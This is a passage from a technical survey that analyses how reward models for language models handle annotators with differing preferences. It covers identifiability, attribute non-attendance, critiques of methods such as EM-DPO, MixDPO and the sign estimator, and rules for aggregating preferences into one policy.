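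The theorem requires that attributes vary continuously around zero difference and that a person's weights be unrelated to which responses she sees. The moments $m_l = \mathbb{E}\|\beta\|^l$ also mustn't grow too fast. The exact requirement, the Carleman condition, is $\sum_l m_l^{-1/l} = \infty$, which ensures that the moments determine the distribution. Normal and exponential distributions meet it. The lognormal, which Hess and colleagues used for the rail commuters' weights, does not, because other distributions have exactly the same moments. Chidambaram and colleagues state the theorem for a smooth density, but the reasoning through moments also holds when many people have a weight of exactly zero.

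A third option may also change how people choose. Grebitus and Roosen found that people ignored more attributes when they had more options, so some of the non-attendance in three-way choices might not occur in pairwise choices.

### When nobody wants the opposite

The proof that binary labels are not enough relies on people with opposite weights. Someone who ignores accuracy gives it a weight of zero, which has no opposite. These papers don't address whether binary labels would be enough if some people ignored accuracy but nobody preferred errors. A short argument shows that they would be, in principle.

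Write $\sigma(z) = \tfrac12 + t(z)$, where $t(-z) = -t(z)$, and let $f$ be the distribution of weights. Pairing each $\beta$ with its opposite gives

$$P(x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \int t(\beta \cdot x)\,\big[f(\beta) - f(-\beta)\big]\,d\beta .$$

Binary shares depend only on $f(\beta) - f(-\beta)$, so one person with weights $\beta$ and one with $-\beta$ together produce the same shares as two people who ignore every attribute.

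Suppose, however, that we know the sign of every attended weight, so some people may ignore accuracy or price, but nobody prefers errors or higher prices. If weights $\beta$ occur in the population, $-\beta$ does not, so the difference for those weights is $f(\beta)$. This includes people who ignore one attribute, because the known signs also rule out the opposite of (0, 1). If the shares of all these people add up to less than 100%, the rest ignore every attribute.

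We still need to show that the choices determine the difference. Suppose populations F and G both have the right signs and produce the same shares for all small $x$. By the two-option expansion, they have the same odd moments. Now consider two mixtures. The first is half F and half a copy of G with everyone's weights reversed in sign. The second is half G and half a copy of F reversed in the same way. Reversing signs leaves even moments unchanged, so the two mixtures have the same even moments. The odd moments cancel to zero in both. If moments determine the distribution, the mixtures are identical. The people with the right signs come from F in the first mixture and from G in the second, so F and G must be the same.

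The argument needs logit noise, attributes that vary continuously around zero, and the same condition on moments. It agrees with earlier work that doesn't assume logit noise. *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2012) shows that binary choices reveal only the "odd part" of the distribution, $\tfrac12[f(\beta) - f(-\beta)]$, and recovers $f$ by doubling the odd part wherever it is positive. This works if some vector $c$ satisfies $c \cdot \beta > 0$ for everyone (Ichimura and Thompson, 1998). If the known signs are all positive, $c = (1, \dots, 1)$ meets this condition for anyone who attends to at least one attribute.

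Gautier and Kitamura consider the condition reasonable in many economic applications, because one weight, such as the weight on price, often has a known sign. One known sign isn't enough when people ignore attributes, because among those who ignore price, people who like polish can still cancel out people who dislike it.

Their theorem doesn't directly cover non-attendance either. It assumes that preference weights have a density, which rules out a group of people whose weight on an attribute is exactly zero, and it assumes that nobody ignores every attribute. Because it doesn't specify the shape of the noise, it also needs attributes that vary without limit. If the noise is assumed to be logit, small variation is enough, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption.

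The known-signs assumption is plausible for accuracy. In the first invented population, the share choosing the accurate response levels off at 80% as errors become more serious, because half of the 40% who ignore accuracy still pick the wrong response. But one label per person isn't enough to tell whether the same 40% always ignore accuracy or everyone ignores it 40% of the time.

The assumption is much riskier for style. Suppose 60% of annotators give polish a weight of 1, 20% give it −1 and 20% ignore it. Their binary labels would look exactly as if 40% gave it a weight of 1 and 60% ignored it, so a developer who assumed that nobody dislikes polish would estimate non-attendance at three times its true rate. Gautier and Kitamura point out that data can contradict an assumption about signs, but these labels wouldn't, because the annotators who dislike polish exactly cancel some of those who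 like it.

Coarse attributes can also make a model's parameters impossible to determine. If accuracy and style are each only present or absent, there are four kinds of informative comparison: only accuracy differs, only style differs, both favour the same response, or they conflict. Each kind gives one choice share. A zero-class model has two unknown weights and three unknown shares of annotators: those who attend to both attributes, only to accuracy, and only to style. Four choice shares can't determine these five unknowns, even if the signs of the weights are known.

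*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states more broadly that anonymous preferences can't reveal even the average reward. That holds if each person's reward for a response can be any number. But if rewards are weighted sums of finely varying attributes and the noise is logit, the two-option expansion gives a way to recover the average. For very small differences, the share is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}[\beta] \cdot x$, so its slope gives the average weights, whatever their signs. Estimating that slope takes a great many labels, because small differences produce votes close to 50%.

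### What repeated labels buy

The counterexample fails as soon as each annotator gives two labels. Suppose half of them give polish a weight of 1 and half give it −1. An annotator who judges two pairs that differ only in polish will then choose the more polished response in both or in neither 61% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who ignores polish. Fewer than a hundred annotators would be enough to detect the difference.

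A developer could recover all of one annotator's weights from her labels on many varied pairs. Her log-odds on each pair equal $\beta \cdot x$, so each pair gives a linear equation in the weights. Chidambaram and colleagues note that solving these equations takes at least as many different comparisons as there are weights, and each probability must be known accurately. For a reward model with thousands of features, no annotator could give enough labels.

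Sorting people into a few types takes far fewer labels. In the three-group example, 60% of annotators attend to accuracy. Suppose one of them judges five pairs that differ only in accuracy and picks the accurate response every time. Someone who ignores accuracy would do that 3.1% of the time. The table shows how much the developer learns if attending to accuracy means a weight of 3, 1 or 0.3. The last column gives the average number of labels needed from someone who attends to accuracy, at each weight, to produce as much evidence as five correct picks at a weight of 3.

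| Weight of those who attend | Chance of five correct picks | Probability she attends, after five | Average labels for equal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 0.97 | 6 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.91 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 6.3% | 0.75 | 290 |

With a weight of 3, five correct picks raise the probability from 0.60 to 0.97, but four correct picks and one mistake raise it only to 0.65. An annotator with a weight of 0.3 is only twice as likely as one with a weight of zero to make five correct picks. The calculation also assumes the developer already knows each type's weights and share, which EM-DPO has to estimate from the same labels.

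### Simulated personalities and countries

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the third option on invented annotators. They used 990 phrases, each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. "Act wild and crazy", for example, scores +1 on extraversion. Three simulated personalities chose the phrases that suited them best, with these weights:

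- P1 (30% of annotators): (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5)
- P2 (30%): (−3, 0, −2, 0, 2.5)
- P3 (40%): (0, 2, 0, 2, 0)

All three have weights of exactly zero on some traits, so the test includes non-attendance, although the paper doesn't describe it that way. P1 and P2 are exact opposites and equally common, which is the worst case for binary labels. Each annotator made one choice, from either two or three phrases.

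The table shows how often the resulting models predicted each personality's preference between two phrases. The last column weights the results by the personalities' shares.

| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate DPO with types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 58.0% |
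| k-means and DPO, three phrases | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% | 57.3% |
| k-means and DPO, two phrases | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% | 56.1% |
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 58.0% |

As the theory predicts, P1 and P2 cancel out in the single model, so it learns mostly from P3 and is close to chance on the other two. With a third phrase, EM-DPO is more accurate on P1 and P2 than with pairs, but slightly less accurate on P3. Overall, it closes about 15% of the gap between the single model and models trained with the types known.

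Besides making the types identifiable, the third phrase probably helps by adding information, because each choice then shows that the favourite beat two others instead of one. The k-means method, which doesn't use the identification result, also did slightly better with three phrases. A fairer test would give the binary version more annotators. The paper reports accuracies without standard errors, and with the 256 evaluation examples it lists, each would be uncertain by about three percentage points.

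The figures for each personality also come from whichever of EM-DPO's policies suited it best on the test data. They don't measure how many annotators the method sorted correctly. The method may also use the wrong number of types. Chidambaram and colleagues chose four for this data, which contains three.

A second experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national polls. Simulated annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 questions, with answers drawn from the poll results for their country. For instance, a Mexican annotator had an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers. The rejected answer was chosen at random from the alternatives.

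With 32 labels per annotator, EM-DPO should have had a much easier task, but there was little accuracy to gain. Weighted by the countries' shares, accuracy was 73.9% for one model for everyone, 74.2% for EM-DPO, and 74.7% for separate models trained with the countries known. EM-DPO did separate preferred from rejected answers by larger reward margins than those separate models, and Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found further structure within the countries. That is hard to believe, because the simulated annotators from one country all draw their answers from the same distribution. Larger margins without higher accuracy may only mean that the predictions were more confident.

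### PAL: annotators between types

EM-DPO assumes that each annotator belongs to one type. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) allows an annotator to be a blend of types. It uses the ideal-point model from psychology, in which each person has an ideal point in a space of possible responses and prefers whichever response is closer to it. Each annotator's ideal point is a weighted average of $K$ prototype points shared by all annotators. For a new annotator, the developer only has to estimate the weights, which takes fewer labels than learning a reward function from scratch.

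Of these methods, only PAL was tested substantially on real people's choices that had not been split by criterion. Its reward models performed about as well as much larger ones on preferences between text summaries and between generated images. But Chen, Rege and colleagues concluded that strict labelling instructions had removed many of the differences between annotators. Clearer differences appeared in a partly synthetic dataset of personas.

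An ideal point is an awkward way to represent someone who ignores an attribute. If the point is halfway between plain and polished, the model predicts that she is indifferent between those two but prefers a moderately polished response to both. Another version of PAL compares directions instead of distances and can give an attribute zero weight. Neither version estimates how many people give an attribute zero weight.

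### MiCRo: types that depend on the prompt

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward functions on top of a frozen reward model, without tracking annotators. A small network predicts from the prompt how much each function should count, and training penalizes the network for relying on just one.

They tested the method on datasets that rate responses by several criteria, such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy. They converted the ratings on each criterion into binary labels, removed pairs on which all criteria agreed from the training data, and mixed the remaining labels. A humour label does not reflect accuracy, so the mixture resembles a population of annotators who each attend to one attribute. However, these "annotators" are criteria, and removing unanimous pairs exaggerates how much they conflict.

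On one of the datasets, RPR, a single pooled reward model correctly predicted 42% of the factual-accuracy labels, worse than chance, while MiCRo predicted 86%. Across nine criteria, MiCRo averaged 82% and the pooled model 66%. The gap was much smaller on another dataset, HelpSteer2, where MiCRo averaged 78% and the pooled model 76%. MiCRo reached these figures after training on 50 examples per criterion, and both these examples and the test prompts stated which criterion to judge. Developers seldom have that information for an annotator who ignores accuracy without saying so.

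### MoPLEx: longer rankings

In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort whole rankings into types using the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks the best response by the logit formula, then the best of those left, and so on. They report that $k$ types are not identifiable from rankings of $m$ responses if $m \le 2k - 1$. Identifying three types would therefore require rankings of at least six responses, which seems to contradict the theorem that three options are enough.

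The two results make different assumptions. Li and colleagues consider a fixed set of responses and let each type score them in any way. Fox and colleagues assume that each person applies the same weights to many different sets, so choices from one set help to explain those from another. Suppose half the annotators rank four responses A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. Rankings of any three responses would look the same if the halves had instead ranked all four A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. From these rankings, we can tell that people disagree about A and B and about C and D, but not whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. If the responses have known attributes, people's choices from other sets can help determine this.

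In a synthetic experiment, Li and colleagues gave each response a list of numbers, one per attribute, and each type of annotator ranked responses by one attribute and ignored the rest. With three or four types, a model trained on pairs sorted annotators no better than random guessing, even with 100,000 rankings. Training on longer rankings recovered the types. But the pairs contained some information, since someone who knew the three types perfectly could sort about 58% of pairwise choices correctly. Every type also preferred a higher number on its own attribute, as in the known-signs argument, but the language model they trained was not constrained to assume this. The failure may therefore be due as much to the model as to the pairwise labels.

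Few datasets contain long rankings, so MoPLEx extends short ones by generating extra responses and placing them below those that annotators ranked. Li and colleagues prove that types are identifiable from the longer rankings, but their proof uses how often each added response would come first. Because MoPLEx always puts the added responses last, they never come first in the training data, and their position adds no new evidence about what an annotator prefers.

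The empirical results are better than this suggests, and one is suspiciously good. On UltraFeedback, which contains rankings of four responses by four criteria, MoPLEx assigned 71% of rankings to the right criterion, compared with 27% for EM-DPO. On Persona, a dataset of pairwise choices for twelve demographic profiles, it assigned 57% of choices to the right profile, compared with 18% for EM-DPO. If the profiles were equally common and the prompt and responses gave no clue to the profile, a method could only guess one profile for each of the two possible choices. Even the best method would then be right only two times in twelve, or 17%. So either some profiles were much more common than others, or the prompts and responses helped identify them.

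### Can any of these models find a zero?

| Model | Assumption about types | Labels it sorts | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO | Each annotator has one type | All labels from one annotator | Simulated annotators |
| PAL | Each annotator blends prototypes | Several labels per annotator | Real choices with little variety; synthetic personas |
| MiCRo | Shares of types depend on the prompt | Single labels, annotator unknown | Ratings split by criterion |
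| MoPLEx | Each ranking comes from one type | Single rankings, annotator unknown | Rankings split by criterion; demographic profiles |

None of the four has a type whose weight on an attribute is fixed at zero, but a type can still end up with almost no weight on accuracy if the data support that. A developer could check by using the type's reward function to score pairs of responses that differ only in accuracy. Equal scores would suggest that the type ignores accuracy, but a slightly higher score for the accurate response could mean either a small weight or an estimation error.

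A better test would compare the fit of reward models with and without zero weights, as Hess and colleagues did for the rail commuters. But the developer would need a measured accuracy attribute whose weight can be set to zero, and a language model's internal features don't provide one ready-made.

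## Continuous distributions of weights: mixed-logit reward models and the sign estimator

A developer using a latent-class reward model must choose how many types of annotator to include. A mixed logit avoids this choice by letting weights vary continuously, which worked well for the rail commuters. Some recent reward models borrow the idea, but only those that let every weight vary between annotators can represent someone who ignores a single attribute, and several let only one number vary.

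### MixDPO: one random number

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, add a random quantity to DPO. In ordinary DPO, the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another is $\sigma(\kappa\Delta)$. Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses in $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and $\kappa$ is a constant that developers often set to 0.1. (It is the $\tau$ of the earlier formulas.) MixDPO draws $\kappa$ from a distribution and minimises the sum over labelled pairs of

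$$-\log \mathbb{E}_\kappa\big[\sigma(\kappa\,\Delta)\big].$$

The distribution is either lognormal or gamma, and training adjusts its two parameters along with the policy. For the lognormal, the software averages over 16 random draws at each update. For the gamma, the average equals an infinite series, which the software cuts off after 1,000 terms. Training takes about 2% longer than DPO with the lognormal and 10% longer with the gamma.

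A higher $\kappa$ describes a more decisive judgment. But $\kappa$ multiplies the whole difference in reward, so like the reliability parameters described earlier, it can represent someone who cares less about everything but not someone who ignores accuracy and attends to style. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers disagreement about how strongly people respond to a shared notion of quality, not about what quality consists of. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) proposes a model that combines one reward with a measure of each annotator's rationality and has the same limit.

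MixDPO is also less like a mixed logit than its name suggests. In the rail commuter model, each person kept the same weights through all ten choices. MixDPO averages over $\kappa$ separately for every comparison and ignores who gave which label. The average $\mathbb{E}_\kappa[\sigma(\kappa\Delta)]$ is therefore another S-shaped curve that rises with $\Delta$ and equals one half when $\Delta$ is zero. In the two-group example, 47.4% of annotators choose the accurate plain response over the inaccurate polished one. MixDPO needs a negative $\Delta$ to produce a share below one half, so it would wrongly rank the inaccurate response higher, as the pooled model does.

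Imai and colleagues trained two small language models on three datasets: PRISM, the English part of Community Alignment, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. For 425 prompts per dataset, GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows how often the trained model won.

| Dataset | Language model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
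|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 11.2 points comes from the first row. An appendix reports a gain of 5.3 points (58.7% to 64.0%) for what seems to be the same comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In the appendix, a lognormal with fixed parameters won 63.5% of the time, while one that learned its parameters with the same learning rate as in the table won 61.0%, so it isn't clear that the gain came from learning how much preferences vary. Imai and colleagues also tried only one value of $\kappa$ for ordinary DPO. Since $\kappa$ affects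 how far the policy drifts from the reference model, tuning it might have produced some of the same gain.

The gamma version of MixDPO did 11 and 17 points worse than DPO on HH-RLHF. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that MixDPO reduces to DPO when preferences are uniform, because it would then have matched DPO.

Imai and colleagues propose the variance of $\kappa$ as a measure of how much preferences differ within a dataset. The variance was generally lowest for HH-RLHF, the dataset they expected to be the most uniform. But only the product $\kappa\Delta$ affects the fit. If training doubles every $\Delta$ and halves every $\kappa$, the predicted probabilities stay the same while the variance falls by three quarters. Dividing the standard deviation of $\kappa$ by its mean would avoid this problem, but it couldn't show whether anyone ignores an attribute.

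### Low-rank personal rewards

A richer model gives each annotator her own list of weights, although nobody gives enough labels to estimate thousands of weights separately. Liu and colleagues, in their statistical survey of RLHF, describe a solution by Lee and others. If $v$ is a list of facts about the annotator and $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of features of a response, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = v^\top \Theta\, \phi(x,y).$$

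The annotator's weights are $\Theta^\top v$. The matrix $\Theta$ has low rank, so everyone's weights are combinations of a few shared lists of weights. With ten facts per annotator in $v$ and 4,096 features, an unrestricted $\Theta$ would have 40,960 entries to estimate. A rank-two $\Theta$ is the product of two thin matrices with 8,212 entries in total.

With rank one, everyone's weights are multiples of a single list, so the model is no better than a reliability parameter at representing someone who ignores one attribute. Unlike a reliability parameter, it allows negative multiples, for people who want the opposite. Rank two is enough for the three-group example, because (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1).

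The model also needs facts about annotators that predict what they ignore. If $v$ contains only age and education, two people of the same age and education get the same weights, even if one checks facts and the other doesn't. Some evidence suggests that demographic facts would not be enough. *PEBS* compared how PRISM participants used the rating scale with six of their characteristics, including age, education and political orientation. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and how high people generally rated remained, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. This result concerns how people use the rating scale, however, not which attributes they consider.

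### Inferring weights from a few examples

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict a person's next choice from several of her labelled comparisons. The model uses no background facts and doesn't need retraining for a new person. Each person has her own full list of weights $\beta$, any of which can be zero.

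For their theory, Sun and colleagues use a very simple transformer. Let $x_l$ be the attribute differences in the $l$-th example, and let $z_l$ be 1 if the person chose the first response and −1 if she chose the second. The predicted chance that she chooses the first response in a new pair with differences $x$ is

$$\sigma\big(m^\top U x\big), \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^N z_l\,x_l.$$

The network summarises each person by the average $m$ and converts it into weights with a matrix $U$ that is the same for everyone. But $m$ isn't proportional to $\beta$ across people. If the differences are Gaussian, independent and of unit variance, Stein's lemma gives $m \to 2\,w(\beta)\,\beta$ as the number of examples grows. Here $w$ is the influence that shrank strong weights in the pooled model, so the factor multiplying $\beta$ depends on $\beta$ itself.

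Suppose $U$ converts the averages of the two kinds of annotator who ignore an attribute into the correct weights, (3, 0) and (0, 1). For annotators with weights of (3, 1), the same matrix would give about (2.9, 0.5). They would seem to value accuracy 5.4 times as much as style, when the true ratio is 3. No single matrix fits all three groups, so training would produce a compromise that could also give some weight to attributes people ignore.

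Sun and colleagues' theorem applies to a network that can only multiply $m$ by a fixed matrix. It doesn't support their conclusion that adapting to new people from binary labels alone is "fundamentally impossible", even with unlimited data and an expressive transformer. Ordinary logistic regression on a new person's labels would recover her weights, given enough varied comparisons.

Sun and colleagues propose recording response times. In the drift-diffusion model, with boundaries at one half and minus one half, the average of $z$ divided by the average response time is exactly $2\beta\cdot x$. This ratio is linear in the weights, so a fixed matrix can decode it. To estimate the two averages, however, they assume that several annotators with identical weights answer each question. A developer would therefore already have to know which annotators share the same weights, the grouping that latent-class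 models are meant to infer.

They tested the idea on invented annotators and on 42 people who chose between pairs of food lotteries. In each lottery, a person had an equal chance of receiving either of two foods. The table shows how accurately GPT-2, a small language model, predicted choices. The last two rows use 16 example choices per prediction.

| Data | Response times | Familiar people | New kinds of people |
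|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | No | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Invented | Yes | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food lotteries | No | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Food lotteries | Yes | 71.0% | 70.5% |

Response times helped most with people unlike those in the training data. The food experiment provides little evidence about non-attendance, though, because its attributes were each person's own ratings of the foods, and someone who doesn't care whether food is healthy has already left health out of her ratings.

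### Shrinking people towards the average

When each person provides only a few labels, estimates of individual weights are very noisy. Statisticians often deal with this by pulling each estimate towards the average, and pulling harder when it rests on less data. *PEBS* applies this technique, called shrinkage, to people's ratings. It starts with a single pooled reward $\hat r$ and models participant $j$'s rating of a response as

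$$\text{rating} = a_j\,\hat r(x,y) + c_j + \text{noise}.$$

The slope $a_j$ shows how strongly her ratings respond to the reward, and the offset $c_j$ shows how generous she is in general. If $\hat a_j$ is the slope estimated from her ratings alone and $\bar a$ is the average slope, the method uses

$$\omega_j\,\hat a_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\bar a, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{T}{T+V_j},$$

where $T$ is the variance of true slopes between people and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of her estimate. It shrinks the offsets in the same way.

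For 1,394 PRISM participants, this reduced the typical error in predicting a rating by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale. Estimating each person separately without shrinkage reduced it to 23.7. Most of the gain came from knowing who gives high or low ratings. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%.

As long as a person's slope is positive, the adjustment can't change which of two responses she is predicted to prefer, because the offset cancels and the slope only rescales the difference. The share of pairs ordered correctly was 68.3% with and without the adjustment. PEBS therefore can't represent someone who ignores one attribute any better than MixDPO can.

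A developer could apply the same shrinkage to each attribute's weight, but it would turn true zeros into small positive weights. In the three-group example, 60% of annotators give accuracy a weight of 3 and 40% ignore it, so the average weight is 1.8 and the variance between people is 2.16. Suppose the developer correctly estimates a weight of zero for someone who ignores accuracy, with a sampling variance of 0.54. Then $\omega$ is 0.8 and her shrunken weight is 0.36. If the sampling variance is 2.16 instead, her shrunken weight is 0.9, and the weight of someone with an estimate of 3 falls to 2.4.

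This is the reverse of the error that Hess and colleagues found in the zero-class model, which turned small weights into zeros. Shrinkage still reduces the average squared error, but it pulls everyone towards 1.8, a weight that nobody has. A developer who knew that every weight was either 0 or 3 could estimate them much more accurately. With roughly normal sampling errors, her best guess for the same person would be almost exactly 0 in the first case and 0.47 in the second.

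Estimates for people who give few ratings move furthest towards the average. The *PEBS* paper reports that predictions became worse for 28% of participants, and recommends checking the effect on minorities when unusual preferences matter.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues don't try to recover anyone's individual weights. They want only the ranking by average utility, and they change the loss function to get it. Let $Y$ be 1 if an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ and 0 otherwise. The sign estimator chooses the reward that minimises

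$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(2Y-1)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big].$$

This loss counts only whether the reward orders each pair as the annotator did. The usual logistic loss also fits the reward to the share of people who prefer each response, and that share depends on both average utility and how preferences vary.

The method works if the majority in every pair prefers the response with the higher average utility. Aouad and colleagues show that this holds when preferences are symmetric around their average. Let $D$ be the average difference in utility between two responses and $e$ a randomly chosen person's departure from it. The share who prefer the first response is

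$$g(D) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(D+e)\big].$$

If $e$ and $-e$ are equally likely, then $g(0) = \tfrac12$, because $\sigma(e) + \sigma(-e) = 1$. Since $g$ increases with $D$, the share is above one half exactly when $D$ is positive.

The paper states the symmetry condition for each response separately, which isn't quite enough. Suppose two responses have the same average utility, and three equal groups of annotators depart from that average by (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) on the first and second response. The departures are symmetric for each response, but the differences between them are −1, −1 and 2, and only 47% of annotators prefer the first response. When utility is a weighted sum of attributes, it is enough for the weights to be jointly symmetric around their mean. The normal distributions common in mixed logits satisfy this condition, but the lognormal does not.

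The sign estimator can succeed where the logistic loss fails. In the earlier three-response example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, it would correctly rank A first, because a majority prefers A to each of the others. It also corrects the pooled model's bias towards style in the example where half the people have weights of (2, −1) and half have (0, 1). These weights are symmetric around (1, 0), so the sign estimator gives style no weight, even though half the people ignore accuracy.

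The sign estimator has some practical drawbacks. Gradient descent can't minimise its loss, which is flat except where it jumps, so Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training. The error bound they prove shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times for an ordinary estimator whose error shrinks with the square root. The method also recovers only the direction of the average weights, not their size, so a developer would have to choose the strength of the penalty on drifting by trial and error.

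### When the ignored attribute breaks the symmetry

If some people give an attribute a weight of $b$ and everyone else ignores it, the weights are symmetric around their mean only if exactly half of the people attend to it. When 60% do, the mean is $0.6b$, so their weights are $0.4b$ above the mean and everyone else's are $0.6b$ below it.

In the two-group example, where only 30% of annotators attend to accuracy, the sign estimator ranks the inaccurate, polished response higher because the majority choose it, although the accurate, plain response has the higher average utility. If the groups were equal in size, 61% would choose the accurate response and the estimator would rank the two correctly.

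When comparisons vary, the result depends on more than one pair. The table assumes unlimited labels and independent Gaussian attribute differences with unit variance.

| Ratio of accuracy weight to style weight | Three groups | Two groups, 30% and 70% | Two equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weights | 2.25 | 1.29 | 3.00 |
| Logistic loss | 1.59 | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| Sign estimator | 2.24 | 0.75 | 3.00 |

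The sign estimator is almost exactly right for the three groups, although their weights aren't symmetric, but it hardly improves on the logistic loss for the unequal pair of groups.

The reason has to do with how the two losses weigh people. Suppose a fitted model values accuracy $\rho$ times as much as style. It is then indifferent to a trade of one unit of accuracy for $\rho$ units of style, which is a step in the direction $u = (1, -\rho)/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$. With two Gaussian attributes, setting the slope of each loss to zero gives

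$$\text{logistic: } \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w(\lVert\beta\rVert)\;\beta\cdot u\big] = 0, \qquad \text{sign: } \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w(\lvert\beta\cdot u\rvert)\;\beta\cdot u\big] = 0,$$

where $\lVert\beta\rVert$ is the overall size of a person's weights and $w(c)$ is the average of $\sigma'(cZ)$ for a standard normal $Z$. The logistic loss gives less influence to anyone with strong weights. The sign loss does so only for people who feel strongly about this particular trade.

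Annotators with weights of (3, 1) weigh the attributes strongly but are close to indifferent about trading one unit of accuracy for 2.24 of style. Switching to the sign loss raises their influence from 0.110 to 0.244. Annotators who consider only accuracy are never close to indifferent about giving it up. In the 30% and 70% example, their influence rises only from 0.115 to 0.135, while the style group's rises from 0.207 to 0.231. The sign estimator therefore helps least when the people who care about an attribute are a minority who care about nothing else.

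### The digital-twin test

In the test on simulated personas described earlier, Aouad and colleagues did not make the weights symmetric. The sign estimator still reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights to 41°, from 63° with the logistic loss, and the share of pairs ranked differently from average utility to 8%, from 12%. (They describe the drop in disagreement as a 40% reduction in the text, but the more exact figures in their appendix, 11.6% and 8.2%, give 29%.) When differences between personas were exaggerated, the sign estimator's angle was 50° and its disagreement 11%, again well below the figures for the logistic loss.

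They also compared the sign estimator with a latent-class method that tracks which persona gave each label, fits a reward model to each of several groups and averages the results. With two groups, the latent-class method did better than the logistic loss but worse than the sign estimator. With three or five, its performance declined, perhaps because each group had too few labels.

So the failure in the two-group example is not inevitable. But the personas may have been an easy test. On a typical pair of responses, two randomly chosen personas differed by only about 10 percentage points in their probability of preferring the first, whereas the groups in the two-group example differ by 68 points when accuracy and style conflict. The personas' 2,880 features also have no labels such as "accuracy", so we can't tell whether any persona ignored something a person would recognise as an attribute.

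### What each model would need

To find annotators who ignore accuracy, MixDPO would need a separate random weight for each attribute, with some probability that the weight is exactly zero, and each annotator's weights would have to stay the same across all her labels. It would then be much like the combined model that Hess and colleagues fitted to the rail commuters. It would also need a measured accuracy attribute, as the latent-class models do.

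The low-rank model would need a rank high enough to represent people ignoring attributes separately, and information about annotators that predicts what they ignore. Their past labels probably predict this better than their demographics. In-context adaptation already uses past labels, but the examples would have to include pairs in which accuracy varies independently of style. Even then, it predicts one person's choices and doesn't estimate how many people have a weight of zero. To estimate that number, a developer could replace the usual shrinkage with a version that pulls each weight either to zero or towards the average among people who attend to that attribute. With few labels, this version would still confuse small weights with zeros.

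The sign estimator can't find groups of annotators, because it discards their identities and returns one ranking. A developer who wants only that ranking but doubts that weights are symmetric could use the response-time method of Echenique and colleagues, which assumes instead that everyone is equally cautious. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that feedback from every type of user on each comparison would also be enough to learn the policy that is best on average, but to collect it, a developer would first have to know each user's type.

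## From several reward functions to one policy: averages, majorities and the worst-off group

A developer who knows what each group prefers still has to decide what a shared chatbot should write when the groups disagree. Common ways of deciding give different answers even in the two-group example, where 30% of people attend only to accuracy and 70% only to style.

### The two groups under four rules

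Suppose the chatbot can answer a prompt with only an accurate plain response or an inaccurate polished one. The accurate response is worth 3 to the accuracy group and 0 to the style group. The polished response is worth 0 to the accuracy group and 1 to the style group. If the chatbot gives the accurate response with probability $p$, the accuracy group's expected utility is $3p$ and the style group's is $1-p$.

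Average utility is $0.3 \times 3p + 0.7(1-p) = 0.7 + 0.2p$. It rises with $p$, so a developer who maximises it always gives the accurate response. A majority vote leads to always giving the polished response, because 70% of people get more from it.

Another option is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. As $p$ increases, $3p$ rises and $1-p$ falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. Solving $3p = 1-p$ gives $p = 1/4$.

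The developer could also minimise the largest regret. A group's regret is the utility it loses because the chatbot doesn't always give its favourite response. This is $3 - 3p$ for the accuracy group and $1 - (1-p) = p$ for the style group. The two regrets are equal at $p = 3/4$, and any other $p$ makes one of them larger.

| Rule | Accurate response shown | Accuracy group's utility | Style group's utility | Average utility |
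|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 100% | 3 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Majority vote | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Worst-off group | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Largest regret | 75% | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

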